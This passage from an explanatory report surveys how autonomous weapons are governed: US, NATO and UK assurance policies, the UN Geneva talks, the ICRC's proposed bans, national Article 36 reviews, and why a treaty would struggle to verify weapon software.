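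Outside inspectors see the least. GAO can question officials and read documents on behalf of Congress, which is more than journalists or campaigners can do. But its October survey relied on people's answers, and the results don't show how often any of the 10 systems fails.

### Rules outside the United States

Allied policies resemble the American one. NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, are almost the same as those in the Department of Defense's directive. They call for testing throughout a system's life and the ability to detect unintended consequences and disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's members buy and operate most of the alliance's weapons, so they also have to do the monitoring. The United Kingdom requires human involvement suited to the context in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. In 2024 its Ministry of Defence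 added JSP 936, a policy on dependable AI that covers systems from development into service. These policies all call for assurance to continue after delivery, but like the directive, they set no general limit on how many problems a monitor may miss.

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The main UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts works there by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The group's task was to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding, and to report to the convention's review conference in 2026.

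The ICRC has called since 2021 for new binding rules. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, as well as human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is relevant to monitoring because a weapon's predictability can change after it enters service. The uncrewed aircraft might be predictable enough in the places where its makers tested it, but not after a move to the desert. The ban would therefore have to cover use as well as purchase, and users would need a way to notice when a weapon no longer met the standard.

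The United States and several allies, including the United Kingdom, have preferred to build on the existing laws of war, with each state testing and reviewing its own weapons. Russia has opposed a new treaty more firmly. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already provides a model for national review. It requires parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party, but its Department of Defense requires legal reviews when it buys or modifies an autonomous weapon.

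National review has practical advantages. A state knows its own weapons, can examine secret data, and can change a test within weeks when the enemy changes tactics, whereas a treaty may take years to amend. But other states have to take the result on trust, because they may be unable to tell from abroad whether a government does thorough reviews or none.

A treaty wouldn't easily solve that problem. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but two aircraft that look identical may carry different software, and a crew can replace it in minutes. To check that a weapon is still predictable, inspectors would need its test results and combat recordings, the data an enemy would most like to have. A more modest rule could require each state to keep tamper-resistant logs and give an agreed investigator access after a suspected unlawful attack. An investigation would come too late for the people in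 the aid convoy, but the rule would give a government a reason to collect the data.
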